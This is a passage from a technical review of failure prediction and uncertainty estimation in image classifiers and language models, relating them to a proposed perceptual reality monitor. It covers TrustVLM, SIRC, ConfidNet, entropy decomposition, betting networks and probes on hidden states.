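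Dong and colleagues beat softmax confidence with a method called TrustVLM, which stores the average features of 16 example pictures for each class. It scores a new picture by adding the softmax confidence to the picture's similarity to the stored examples of the class CLIP chose. If CLIP calls a dog a seaplane, the picture should look unlike the stored seaplanes. With a separate vision network to compute the features, average AUROC rose to 0.87. Picture similarity alone reached only 0.77, so the two scores evidently contain different information. The comparison is not quite even, because TrustVLM uses labeled examples and a second network that softmax confidence doesn't need.

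*ViLU* (2025) also reports better results from a learned failure predictor. A standard confidence score for CLIP had an AUROC of only 0.64 on satellite images, where CLIP's accuracy was 36%. A confidence score may therefore be least useful where the model makes the most errors. Softmax confidence is hard to beat with other formulas applied to the same network, but these results suggest that additional data or training can improve on it.

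### When every answer is wrong

Novelty detection is well justified as a way to predict errors when the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes. A classifier can only answer with a class on its list, so every answer it gives for a new class is wrong by definition, as Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) point out in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*. The failure label and the outlier label therefore coincide for these images. If the 200 unfamiliar photographs in the earlier example had shown cows instead of foreign signs, a perfect novelty detector would have caught 200 of the 240 errors without flagging any correct answers.

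A classifier's confidence may give no warning when an unfamiliar input closely resembles a known class. The viceroy butterfly looks almost exactly like the monarch, and ImageNet-1k includes the monarch but not the viceroy. All 525 classifiers that Galil and colleagues studied labeled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. A thin black line across the viceroy's hindwing distinguishes the two species, and a novelty detector might respond to that line if the network's features preserve it.

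Galil and colleagues found that classifiers tended to be better at detecting new classes if they were more accurate, or if their confidence more reliably ranked correct predictions above errors on familiar classes. The choice of score can improve error prediction while worsening the detection of new classes, or the reverse, but a better network may improve both.

However, the defence doesn't cover errors on familiar images, and Bernhardt and colleagues expect most inputs in most medical deployments to be familiar. If only 20 of the car's 1,000 photographs show cows, and the classifier mislabels all 20 plus 5% of the other 980, it makes 69 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches only the 20 involving cows. Jaeger and colleagues accept novelty as the right target for tasks with no classifier, such as searching unlabeled data for anomalies. They object to testing a safety system for a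 classifier without checking whether it catches that classifier's errors.

### Using both scores

An engineer who wants to catch both kinds of error can use two scores with a threshold for each. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an answer only if the novelty score and softmax confidence both pass:

$$s_{\text{OOD}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{OOD}} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{ID}}(x) \geq \tau_{\text{ID}}$$

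For an ImageNet transformer tested on a mixture of familiar and clearly unfamiliar images, softmax confidence alone had an AURC of 98 and Mahalanobis distance alone had 99. Combining them lowered the AURC to 77. When the unfamiliar images were more similar to the training classes, combining them helped less, with an AURC of 226 compared with 241 for softmax confidence and 252 for Mahalanobis distance.

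These gains are optimistic because, at each level of coverage, the measure uses the pair of thresholds that performs best on the test results. Two scores can then never do worse than one, because setting one threshold low enough lets every input pass it.

Li, Sha and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing the thresholds on one set of images and applying them to another. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and labels correctly. F1 was 24.4% using only softmax confidence, 24.9% using only a novelty score called ReAct, and 26.0% using both. Choosing the two thresholds on the test images themselves would have given 31.9%. In this test, poor threshold transfer therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, while adding ReAct to softmax confidence raised it by only 1.6.

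Xia and Bouganis instead merge two scores into one number. Their method, SIRC, starts from softmax confidence $S_1$ and adds a score $S_2$ that tends to be lower for unfamiliar images, such as the total size of the hidden features. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on familiar images, their suggested settings give

$$C = -(1 - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-(S_2 - \mu + 3\sigma)/\sigma}\right)$$

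An image with a confidence of 0.9 and an average $S_2$ has $C = -0.1 \times 1.05 = -0.105$. If its $S_2$ is instead five standard deviations below the mean, the bracket grows to 8.39 and $C$ drops to −0.839, which is lower than the −0.525 of an image with an average $S_2$ and a confidence of 0.5. Among familiar images the bracket stays close to 1, so SIRC ranks them almost exactly as softmax confidence does and predicts errors about as well. But when confidence is exactly 1, $C$ is 0, the highest possible value, however unfamiliar the features are.

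Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC consistently matched or beat softmax confidence on convolutional networks. Li, Sha and colleagues found a less consistent benefit. When the mixture included clearly unfamiliar images, this version of SIRC lowered AURC from 368 to 355 for a CIFAR-100 network but raised it from 98 to 102 for the ImageNet transformer.

A detector can also report the kind of error. In *FailSAE* (2026), a small network uses CLIP's hidden activations to sort each answer into one of four groups: correct, wrong on a familiar image, wrong because the image is out-of-distribution, or wrong because someone altered the image to deceive the model. This distinguishes errors that a single score would merge, but the network needs training examples of each kind.

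### Why a correct label is not a reliable percept

Failure prediction comes closer than novelty detection to the third requirement for a reality monitor, which is judging whether perceptual activity reflects the world now. Whether a label is wrong depends on what is in front of the camera, not on how closely the input resembles the training data. If the pattern for a stop sign lingers after the car has passed the sign, the label "stop" is wrong. A perfect failure predictor would flag this error, but a novelty detector would not. However, the benchmarks described here test detectors on single images, so a detector could score perfectly without ever being tested on this kind of error.

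Even a perfect failure predictor evaluates only the label, not the activity that produced it. Suppose the car reaches another stop sign while the old pattern is still active. The label "stop" is now correct by luck, so the failure predictor accepts it. A reality monitor should reject the activity, because it comes from a sign the car has already passed.

A network may also accurately represent a viceroy's orange wings and black veins but mislabel the butterfly as a monarch. A failure predictor should flag that label, but a reality monitor has no reason to reject the wings. If the list of classes had contained "butterfly" instead of particular species, the same hidden activity could have led to a correct label. The failure predictor's output would then change with no change in the network's perception.

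Research on automated aircraft landing comes closer to treating the representation as a separate target. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies Guérin and colleagues' idea of model scope, which still concerns whether the system's output is acceptable. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a similar term for a different test. It cites guidance from the European aviation regulator that distinguishes between monitoring a system's input, output and internal "situation representation". Its proposed monitor checks whether the hidden activity contains the meaningful features that the final part of the network relies on. If they are missing, the monitor discards the prediction, even when the picture looks normal and the output is confident. This tests the representation, but the presence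 of runway features does not show that a runway is causing them now, because a pattern left over from an earlier video frame could contain every feature the monitor checks for.

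## Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A failure predictor's score does not show why a label is likely to be wrong. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training data cannot reduce it. For example, a snow-covered sign may look equally like "yield" and "stop", even to a classifier that has learned both signs well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more training data could reduce it. A foreign sign may be clear and still get a doubtful label because the training data included nothing like it.

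*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from little data. Pearce and colleagues give the example of a network trained on handwritten digits. A shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 should cause aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of clothing should cause epistemic uncertainty.

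### Splitting the entropy

A single list of class probabilities does not show which kind of uncertainty is present. The usual way to separate them uses an ensemble, a group of classifiers (its members) that all label the same input. Entropy measures how evenly a list of probabilities is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. If member $m$ gives the probabilities $p_m$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all $M$ members, then

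$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $y$ is the label and $\theta$ is the parameters, the trained numbers that differ between members. The mutual information $I(y;\theta)$ is how much, on average, learning which member's parameters are correct would reduce uncertainty about the label. It is large when the members' predictions disagree.

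Suppose an ensemble of two models assigns probabilities to "yield" and "stop". If both members give (0.5, 0.5), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0 and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one member gives (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1), the average is again (0.5, 0.5), but each member's entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. Members that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are in between, with 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic. The softmax confidence of the averaged prediction is 0.5 in all three cases.

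### Where the members come from

In Bayesian terms, many parameter settings remain plausible to some degree given the training data, and the members of an ensemble should be a sample of these settings. Nobody can compute the full range of plausible settings for a large network, so engineers approximate it. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately on the same data, each from a different random start. Five members therefore take five times as much computation to train and run as one.

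Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. The engineer runs it many times on the same photograph, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and treats each output as one ensemble member's prediction. A shallow ensemble also saves compute by putting several output layers on top of shared hidden features. The members of any ensemble can all make the same mistake, so low mutual information shows only that they agree.

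### Two measures that rise and fall together

If the split works in practice, mutual information should be better at detecting errors on new classes, where the network lacks knowledge, and average entropy should be better on familiar images. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two measures in their FD-Shifts benchmark, using Monte Carlo dropout. Average entropy was generally better on familiar images, as expected, but mutual information had no general advantage on unfamiliar ones. When a convolutional network was tested on new classes of wildlife photograph, average entropy had an AURC of 175 and mutual information 218 (lower is better). Mutual information was slightly better for a CIFAR-100 network tested on house numbers, at 535 against 544.

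In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh measured how closely the two terms correlate. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For all twelve methods that produce members or something equivalent, the correlation on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous images, so networks train on fewer of them. But the researchers estimate, from a related decomposition, that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

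Mahalanobis distance and the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, two unrelated scores with a correlation of only 0.15, did better as a pair than any decomposition. Mucsányi and colleagues measured aleatoric uncertainty by how much the people who had labeled each image disagreed. Nearly all methods had a correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement, while Mahalanobis distance had none. The distance was also best at detecting mildly corrupted images, but the researchers had tuned it on corruptions of that severity, and its lead disappeared at the next level. The evidence that the distance doesn't measure aleatoric uncertainty is therefore stronger than the evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty.

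The two terms probably move together partly because the aleatoric term is itself an estimate. A classifier never trained on cows has no basis for estimating how ambiguous a picture of a cow is. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), a blog post that reviews this literature, adds that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce flatter class probabilities. These raise the average entropy, so lack of knowledge increases the aleatoric term, which is supposed to exclude it.

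Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make this point more generally. Researchers want to know how much uncertainty would remain after unlimited training data, but the formula only estimates this from the data so far. Suppose a model has to predict a coin toss before it has any data, and it treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. It gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the entropy of its prediction is 1 bit. Averaging the entropy over all the possible biases gives 0.72 bits, which the formula counts as aleatoric, and the remaining 0.28 bits count as epistemic. The formula gives this split whatever the coin's actual bias, although enough tosses would remove the whole bit of uncertainty if the coin has two heads and none of it if the coin is fair.

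Mutual information still works well for choosing which examples to label next, and engineers use it for this. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that it is a better estimate of how much information the next label will give about the parameters than of how far uncertainty will fall in the long run.

### What counts as reducible

The critics also dispute the definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, consider a belief split between two opposite models, like the ensemble whose members give (1, 0) and (0, 1). If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between plausible models, it is at its maximum here. If it depends on how many models are still plausible, it is close to zero, because the data have ruled out all but two. If it is distance from the training data, as with Mahalanobis distance, it depends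 on the input and can't be determined from the two predictions.

"Irreducible" is also ambiguous, because whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on the kind of model and on what the system can do. When an engineer fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data there is, but fitting a curve would remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, so the uncertainty in an ambiguous request is irreducible only if the chatbot has to answer at once. Similarly, a car may be unable to identify a distant sign from one video frame but able to identify it after driving closer.

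Michel speculates that the brain may reuse the reality monitor to decide when to stop gathering sensory evidence. The brain would settle on an interpretation quickly when a signal is clear and wait longer when it is ambiguous. Waiting helps only if looking longer could reduce the ambiguity, so the monitor could not treat all noise in the current signal as irreducible.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision instead of from two kinds of uncertainty. They define uncertainty as the expected loss of a system's best action, where both the loss and the choice of action are judged by the system's own beliefs. If the loss is the squared error of a guess, the uncertainty is the variance, and a different loss gives the entropy. How much of the uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss, how the system learns and what data it will collect. They warn that a model's uncertainty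 comes from its own beliefs, which may not match reality, so the uncertainty alone can't show whether to trust the model.

### More road signs, the same cows

Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. As the amount of familiar training data grows, fewer settings of the parameters remain plausible. With unlimited data, only one setting is left, so the members of an ensemble become identical networks that give the same output, and epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input. Unfamiliar inputs, such as a cow on the road, can still occur, so zero epistemic uncertainty doesn't show that an input is familiar.

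To illustrate this, they trained a single new layer to sort the hidden features of an ImageNet-trained network into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They used the Laplace approximation, which describes the plausible settings of that layer with a Gaussian around the best-fitting one. As they added training data, the Gaussian narrowed and the detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a single network that used only the best-fitting setting.

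The argument assumes that enough data determine the parameters. This is reasonable for one layer on top of fixed features, but a deep network may have many parameter settings that give the same outputs for every possible road sign and different outputs for cows. More photographs of signs would not rule out those settings, so the members of a deep ensemble might still disagree about cows. The experiment does not test this possibility. In practice the benefit seems modest, since Pearce and colleagues report that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improve on the AUROC of softmax confidence by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

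### Which uncertainty a reality monitor needs

There is a good case that a reality monitor tracks aleatoric uncertainty. Michel notes that tracking the signal-to-noise ratio, probably the monitor's most important cue, amounts to tracking how well the perceptual system can tell features apart. Suppose two equally common signs produce activity with the same Gaussian noise, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. The best reading of that activity will still confuse the signs with probability $\Phi(-d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. This is about 2% when $d = 4$ and 31% when $d = 1$. Training cannot reduce this error any further, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. A monitor that measured it would hold back states too noisy to use.

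The argument for epistemic uncertainty is that a signal without noise can still misrepresent the world. If a cow in bright sunlight produces a strong "yield" pattern, the network is wrong because it has never learned what cows look like. Michel's monitor indicates how reliably a signal represents the world, and a system with no relevant experience has no basis for classifying the signal as reliable.

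However, both measures are about which label is correct. PRM seems to need the probability that the world is causing this activity now. If $a$ is the activity, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{world} \mid a) = \frac{p(a \mid \text{world})\,P(\text{world})}{p(a \mid \text{world})\,P(\text{world}) + p(a \mid \text{internal})\,P(\text{internal})}$$

With equal prior probabilities, this is the formula for an ideal GAN discriminator, with perceptual activity in place of images. The formula is a natural way to express "101 reflects the world as it is right now" as a number, although Michel does not define the monitor's verdict as a probability. The three proposals give different results for fog, a novel animal and a vivid mental image.

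Suppose fog makes it impossible to tell whether a sign says "yield" or "stop". Aleatoric uncertainty is high, so a monitor that relied on it would reject the state, even though a real sign is causing the faint red patch in the network's features. A person in the same position would see a vague shape and believe that something was there. Epistemic uncertainty depends on how much fog was in the training data, so further training could reduce it even if the fog was just as thick. The probability of an external cause stays high until the activity hardly stands out from the noise. At that point the label and the source are both in doubt, which is why the signal-to-noise ratio is informative about both. The label can also be in doubt when the source is not, as when someone draws a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 in thick black ink.

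A person who meets a pangolin for the first time may have no idea what it is, yet see it as clearly as they would see a dog. Epistemic uncertainty about the species is high, so a monitor that tracked it would withhold the sight of anything sufficiently new. Aleatoric uncertainty should be low in good light, so a monitor that tracked it would correctly let the sight through, although the measured value may rise because unfamiliar inputs flatten the probabilities. The probability of an external cause is high for the animal's outline, scales and movement. It is also high when a road-sign network responds to the pangolin with its "yield" pattern, because light from the animal produces that pattern. A monitor that only holds back internally generated signals should let the pattern through, even though the label is wrong. If the monitor also has to judge accuracy, epistemic uncertainty could help.

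A vivid mental image is the hardest case for both standard measures. If a network could recreate the features of a stop sign without seeing one, and several output layers read those features, they would all classify it as a stop sign with near certainty. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would both be close to 0 bits. If the activity is equally likely during imagery and perception, it doesn't help distinguish them, so the monitor needs another cue. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of such patterns have an external cause, or odds of 9 to 1. If this pattern changes at will, and such control is 20 times as common for imagery as for perception, the odds of an external cause fall to 0.45 to 1 and the probability to 0.31.

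A deep ensemble might catch some internally generated activity by accident. If noise inside one member produced a stop-sign pattern, the other members would still respond to the empty road, and the mutual information would rise. But if the car's software carried over old features in every member, they would all detect a sign that the car had already passed, and the mutual information would stay low.

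The probability of an external cause concerns the source of a system's activity and isn't a third kind of uncertainty, since uncertainty about the source can itself be aleatoric or epistemic. It would be aleatoric if imagery matched perception on every available cue, because the source would then be irreducibly ambiguous. It would be epistemic if the monitor had a wrong estimate of the system's noise level, as in Michel's explanation of blindsight, because the monitor could in principle learn the correct level. Entropy can't replace the probability, since probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 both have an entropy of 0.14 bits, although the first means "almost certainly real" and the second "almost certainly internal". To estimate the probability, an engineer would need examples of internally generated activity with known causes, but ordinary training data for a classifier contain only pictures and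 their labels.

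## Second networks trained on a first network's hidden states

When engineers can't write a formula for a percept's reliability, they can train a network to estimate it. This second-order network takes another network's hidden features as input and estimates whether that network is right. What it responds to depends on its training, and researchers have mostly trained such networks on the first network's mistakes.

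### Networks that place bets

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, start from the idea that what a network learns is knowledge "in" the network but not "for" it. A digit classifier can use its hidden features only to produce a label. A second network could use the same features for something else, such as betting on whether the label is right. Psychologists use such bets to measure awareness in people, assuming that someone who is aware of the basis for a decision will bet high when it is right and low when it is wrong.

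The first network had 7 input units for the segments of a digit on a digital watch, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its hidden units fed a second network, which also had 100 hidden units and had two outputs, one for a high wager and one for a low wager. Over 200 rounds of training, the share of good bets fell to chance at about round 40, when the first network got half the digits right, and then rose.

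Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that at this point the second network gave up a safe strategy of low bets and began to search the hidden features for signs of error. A simpler explanation is that it placed whichever bet was more likely to succeed given the first network's overall accuracy. If the first network is right with probability $p$, this strategy succeeds with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is 90% when $p = 0.1$, 50% when $p = 0.5$, and nearly 100% once the first network has learned the digits. The reported curve has the same general shape, and the second network did mostly bet low early on and high later. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the bets depended on the hidden features.

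*Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) models three experiments in which people placed bets. Only the model of a card-gambling task has a second network that reads the first network's hidden units. In the other two, the first network learns to reproduce its input, and a layer of comparator units subtracts each output from the matching input. The second network uses these differences to place its bets.

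One of the comparator designs simulates blindsight. The human data come from GY, a patient who can locate some stimuli without being aware of seeing them. Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to locate a stimulus and bet on their answers, then tested them on the same patterns with and without added noise. The table gives the results, with the rates of high bets calculated from the published percentages.

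| | Right answers | High bets when right | High bets when wrong | Good bets overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 37% | 9% | 48.5% |
| Networks, clean patterns | 80% | 63% | 23% | 66% |

On noisy patterns, the networks bet high four times as often on right answers as on wrong ones, whereas GY's bets on faint stimuli showed no such pattern. Noise mainly made high bets rare, which lowered the overall figure to 48.5%, close to chance. Pasquali and colleagues conclude that the networks bet at chance on these patterns, like a person who performs well without awareness, but the simulation reproduces only GY's poor betting and not his inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

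In the second comparator design, the researchers trained the second network to bet on random patterns, then kept it unchanged while the first network started from scratch on letter strings from an artificial grammar. After a short period of learning, the first network got 72% of the strings right, and the second bet high on 51% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The betting transferred to new material, though modestly, because a large difference between input and output indicates a poor match whatever the patterns are.

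In the gambling design, where the second network reads the first network's hidden units, good betting emerged later than good card choices when the second network learned slowly, and alongside them when it learned quickly. Pasquali and colleagues consider this a weaker kind of metacognition, because what the second network learns is tied to one task.

For reality monitoring, too, the comparator may be the more useful design. If a network reconstructed the scene from the features of a stop sign carried over from an earlier video frame, the reconstruction would contain a sign where the current frame shows empty road, and the comparator would detect the difference. It would also react to reconstruction errors, so it would need a way to distinguish them from a sign that is no longer there.

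### ConfidNet

ConfidNet applies the second-network idea to modern image classifiers. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) attach five layers to the classifier's last hidden layer. These layers output a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to match the probability the classifier gives to the *true* class.

Suppose the road-sign classifier gives "yield" 0.6, "stop" 0.35 and "speed limit" 0.05. Softmax confidence is 0.6 whatever the sign is, but the true-class probability is 0.6 if the sign says "yield" and 0.35 if it says "stop". With $K$ classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the predicted label is right, and one below $1/K$ guarantees that it is wrong. Between these values, the predicted label can be right or wrong. For example, the true-class probability is 0.45 both when a classifier outputs (0.45, 0.40,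 0.15) for a yield sign, which is right, and when it outputs (0.55, 0.45, 0) for a stop sign, which is wrong.

The true class is unknown once the car is on the road, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability from the hidden features $h$. Training minimises the average squared error over labeled images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat{c}(h_i) - p_{y_i}(x_i)\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{c}(h_i)$ is ConfidNet's output for image $i$, and $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label $y_i$. The classifier itself stays fixed.

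ConfidNet beat softmax confidence on all six of the original tests, though often by little. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.915 with softmax confidence and 0.921 with ConfidNet. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it was 0.857 with softmax confidence and 0.863 with ConfidNet. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-100 classifier's right answers, softmax confidence also accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers, while ConfidNet accepted 63.0%.

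A shortage of mistakes makes ConfidNet hard to train. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 96% of its training images but only 66% of held-out ones, so the training images include few examples of the mistakes ConfidNet has to detect. Setting aside 10% of the images for ConfidNet helped very slightly on CIFAR-100 and hurt on the other five tests, where the classifiers also made few mistakes on held-out images. The shortage may be why the true-class probability worked better as a target on CIFAR-10 than a right-or-wrong label. The probability gives ConfidNet something to learn from every image, including the many that the classifier gets right.

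ConfidNet did not beat the softmax scores across the FD-Shifts benchmark, and its results varied widely. On familiar wildlife photographs, its AURC was 143, against 62 for softmax confidence (lower is better). On familiar tissue slides it did better, with 5.0 against 10.1. On CIFAR-100 the two were close for both familiar images (72.7 against 70.2) and corrupted ones (290 against 289). Jaeger and colleagues confirmed ConfidNet's advantage in AUROC on the CIFAR datasets, but averaging softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout gave a lower AURC on familiar images because it also made the classifier more accurate.

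In the last stage of training ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues copy the classifier's earlier layers and adjust the copy to improve the confidence estimate. The final ConfidNet processes the photograph through this copy and no longer reads the features that the classifier uses, so a fault that disturbed those features would not change its score. The adjustment improves error prediction, but the resulting detector doesn't meet the second requirement for a reality monitor, access to the perceptual activity itself. The earlier version, which does read the classifier's features, also beat softmax confidence, but by a smaller margin.

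### One second-order network for each layer

Butlin and colleagues describe how an engineer could implement PRM with second-order networks. A first network produces perceptual representations in a hierarchy of layers. Each layer has its own second-order network, which takes that layer's activity as input and outputs the probability that the layer's representation is veridical (true to the world). In 2023, Butlin and colleagues knew of no attempt to implement PRM in an AI system.

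The target differs from ConfidNet's because a representation can be veridical even when the label is wrong. Ordinary image collections don't include this target, so Butlin and colleagues suggest several substitutes, which would treat the carried-over stop sign in different ways.

Averaging reduces random noise. If a unit's activity varies around its correct value with a standard deviation of 5, the average of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of 1. The engineer can treat that average as the correct value and train the second-order network to give a low score to readings far from it. But this works only if the scene stays the same and the errors cancel out. The carried-over sign is in every reading, so it would remain in the average.

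Comparing two senses can expose a persistent error. Butlin and colleagues give the example of using vision to check a sound. Similarly, a car could compare its camera with a laser scanner. If the scanner detected nothing at the roadside, the stop-sign representation would count as false in training. This works only for things both senses can detect, and only if they don't share the fault.

The system can also move and check whether the percept changes as it should. As the car approaches a real sign, the sign should grow in the image and drift towards the edge. A pattern left over from an earlier frame would do neither. This is perhaps the best of the suggested signals for detecting the carried-over sign, and it needs no second sensor.

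When no such check is available, the second-order network could learn to predict the next representation from earlier ones and give a low score when the prediction fails. Random internal noise, which is hard to predict, would score low, but a frozen stop sign would score high because it is perfectly predictable. Deliberate imagery could also score high, since someone who decides to imagine a pink bear can predict that one will appear. Butlin and colleagues therefore suggest using the amount of deliberate control as a further signal.

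Their last group of proposals gives the second-order network a model of how the world produces sensory data. If the first network proposes a cause $z$ for the data $x$, the second can score it by

$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\,p(x \mid z)$$

Stop signs are common, so $p(z)$ may be fairly high. But a stop sign in front of the camera would almost never produce a picture of empty road, so $p(x \mid z)$ is tiny and the carried-over sign gets a low score. Like the comparator, the method needs both the sensory data and the representation. Butlin and colleagues point out that it can fail if an imagination module drives both the sensory and the perceptual layers coherently enough, because the second-order network would then tag the imagined object as real.

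### Probes and self-reports in language models

Most recent work on second-order networks concerns language models. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum of hidden features, trained to predict something from a model's hidden states. FailSAE applies a similar idea to the vision-language model CLIP.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of proof that were not in the probe's training data.

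Most of that information was also available without a probe. The difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89. The model always answered "yes" because this difference always favored "yes". Moving the threshold away from zero raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, with 8 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.99 and the logit difference 0.98.

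Researchers can also train the model itself, rather than a second network, to report what it knows. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask the model a trivia question in one conversation and ask in a separate one whether it knows the answer. They then create many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, score each copy on both questions, and shift the model towards the changes that scored well. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a correct self-report. If only the self-report counted, a model could get full marks by answering every question wrong and saying it didn't know the answers.

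They measure the result with a type-2 version of the sensitivity measure $d'$:

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model says it knows the answer when its answer is right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says so when its answer is wrong. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate to standard deviations of a Gaussian. A model whose self-reports carry no information has a $d'$ of 0. Raw agreement can mislead. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its performance on 91% of questions, but it got 93% of them right, so its self-reports would have matched more often if it had said "I know" every time. It said it knew 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, so its $d'$ was only 0.68.

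Training raised the $d'$ of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 0.29 to 1.02. Before training, the model claimed to know 23% of the answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, it claimed to know 71% and 31%. The $d'$ of four other small models rose from between 0.04 and 0.64 to about 0.9. Park and colleagues report that the improvement transferred to other datasets and to languages other than English. It also transferred to invented facts that they had taught the model beforehand, although the training included no questions about whether the model knew those facts.

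By the same measure, the blindsight networks scored about 0.99 on noisy patterns and 1.09 on clean ones, while GY scored −0.25 on faint stimuli and 1.68 on clear ones. The noise therefore barely reduced the networks' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Hard inputs or unreliable states

A second-order network may learn which inputs are hard without monitoring the first network. Suppose a car's classifier mislabels 30% of snowy signs and 2% of clear ones, and half of 1,000 test photographs are snowy. A second-order network that only detects snow, and gives every snowy photograph the same low confidence score and every clear one the same higher score, predicts the classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.76. It would give the same scores if the classifier were switched off. Hidden features usually contain information about snow, so a network trained on them can learn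 this shortcut and appear to monitor the classifier.

The same is true of self-reports. A language model could get a fairly high $d'$ by judging how obscure a question sounds, just as a stranger could guess which questions most people would get wrong.

The control is a predictor trained on the same errors without access to the first network's hidden states. It receives either the input alone or the hidden states of a different model given the same input. If it predicts the errors as well as the second-order network does, the second-order network's success is no evidence of monitoring.

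Input-only predictors work better on some tasks than others. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of small models that run on local devices, trained a classifier to predict from the question text alone whether a model would answer correctly. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of reasoning tasks but only 0.53 on medical questions. The wording of the reasoning tasks showed how difficult they were, while success on the medical questions depended more on which facts the model knew.

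The value of hidden states also depends on the strength of the text-based baseline they are compared with. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe on a model's hidden states to predict whether its eventual answer would be right, before the answer appeared in the text. The probe scored 0.758, against 0.641 for a simple classifier that used the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens (words or parts of words) of the response. But a fine-tuned language model that read the visible text did about as well as the hidden states across different questions. Hidden states still carried some signal about which of two responses to the *same* question would be right, which question difficulty can't explain because it is the same for both responses.

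Reading another model's states can be an even tougher test. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, a probe on the states of a different model, Phi-3.5, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.99, better than the probe on Qwen's own states. Since Qwen always said "yes", predicting its errors only required identifying the invalid conclusions, a judgement about logic that any sufficiently capable model can make.

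In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether each of three language models of similar size would answer questions correctly. For each model, one probe used its own hidden states and others used the states of other models. The questions came from five sets, three about facts and two about mathematics. On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no reliable advantage over those of other models.

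One possible reason is that the models tend to fail on the same questions. Their results matched on about 80% of factual questions, so a perfect predictor of one model's success would also be right about another's 80% of the time. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the test on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now had a small advantage. With a larger fourth model included, the gain in AUROC on one trivia set was between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which would make sense if it came from the model retrieving particular facts. In mathematics there was no advantage even on questions where the models' results differed.

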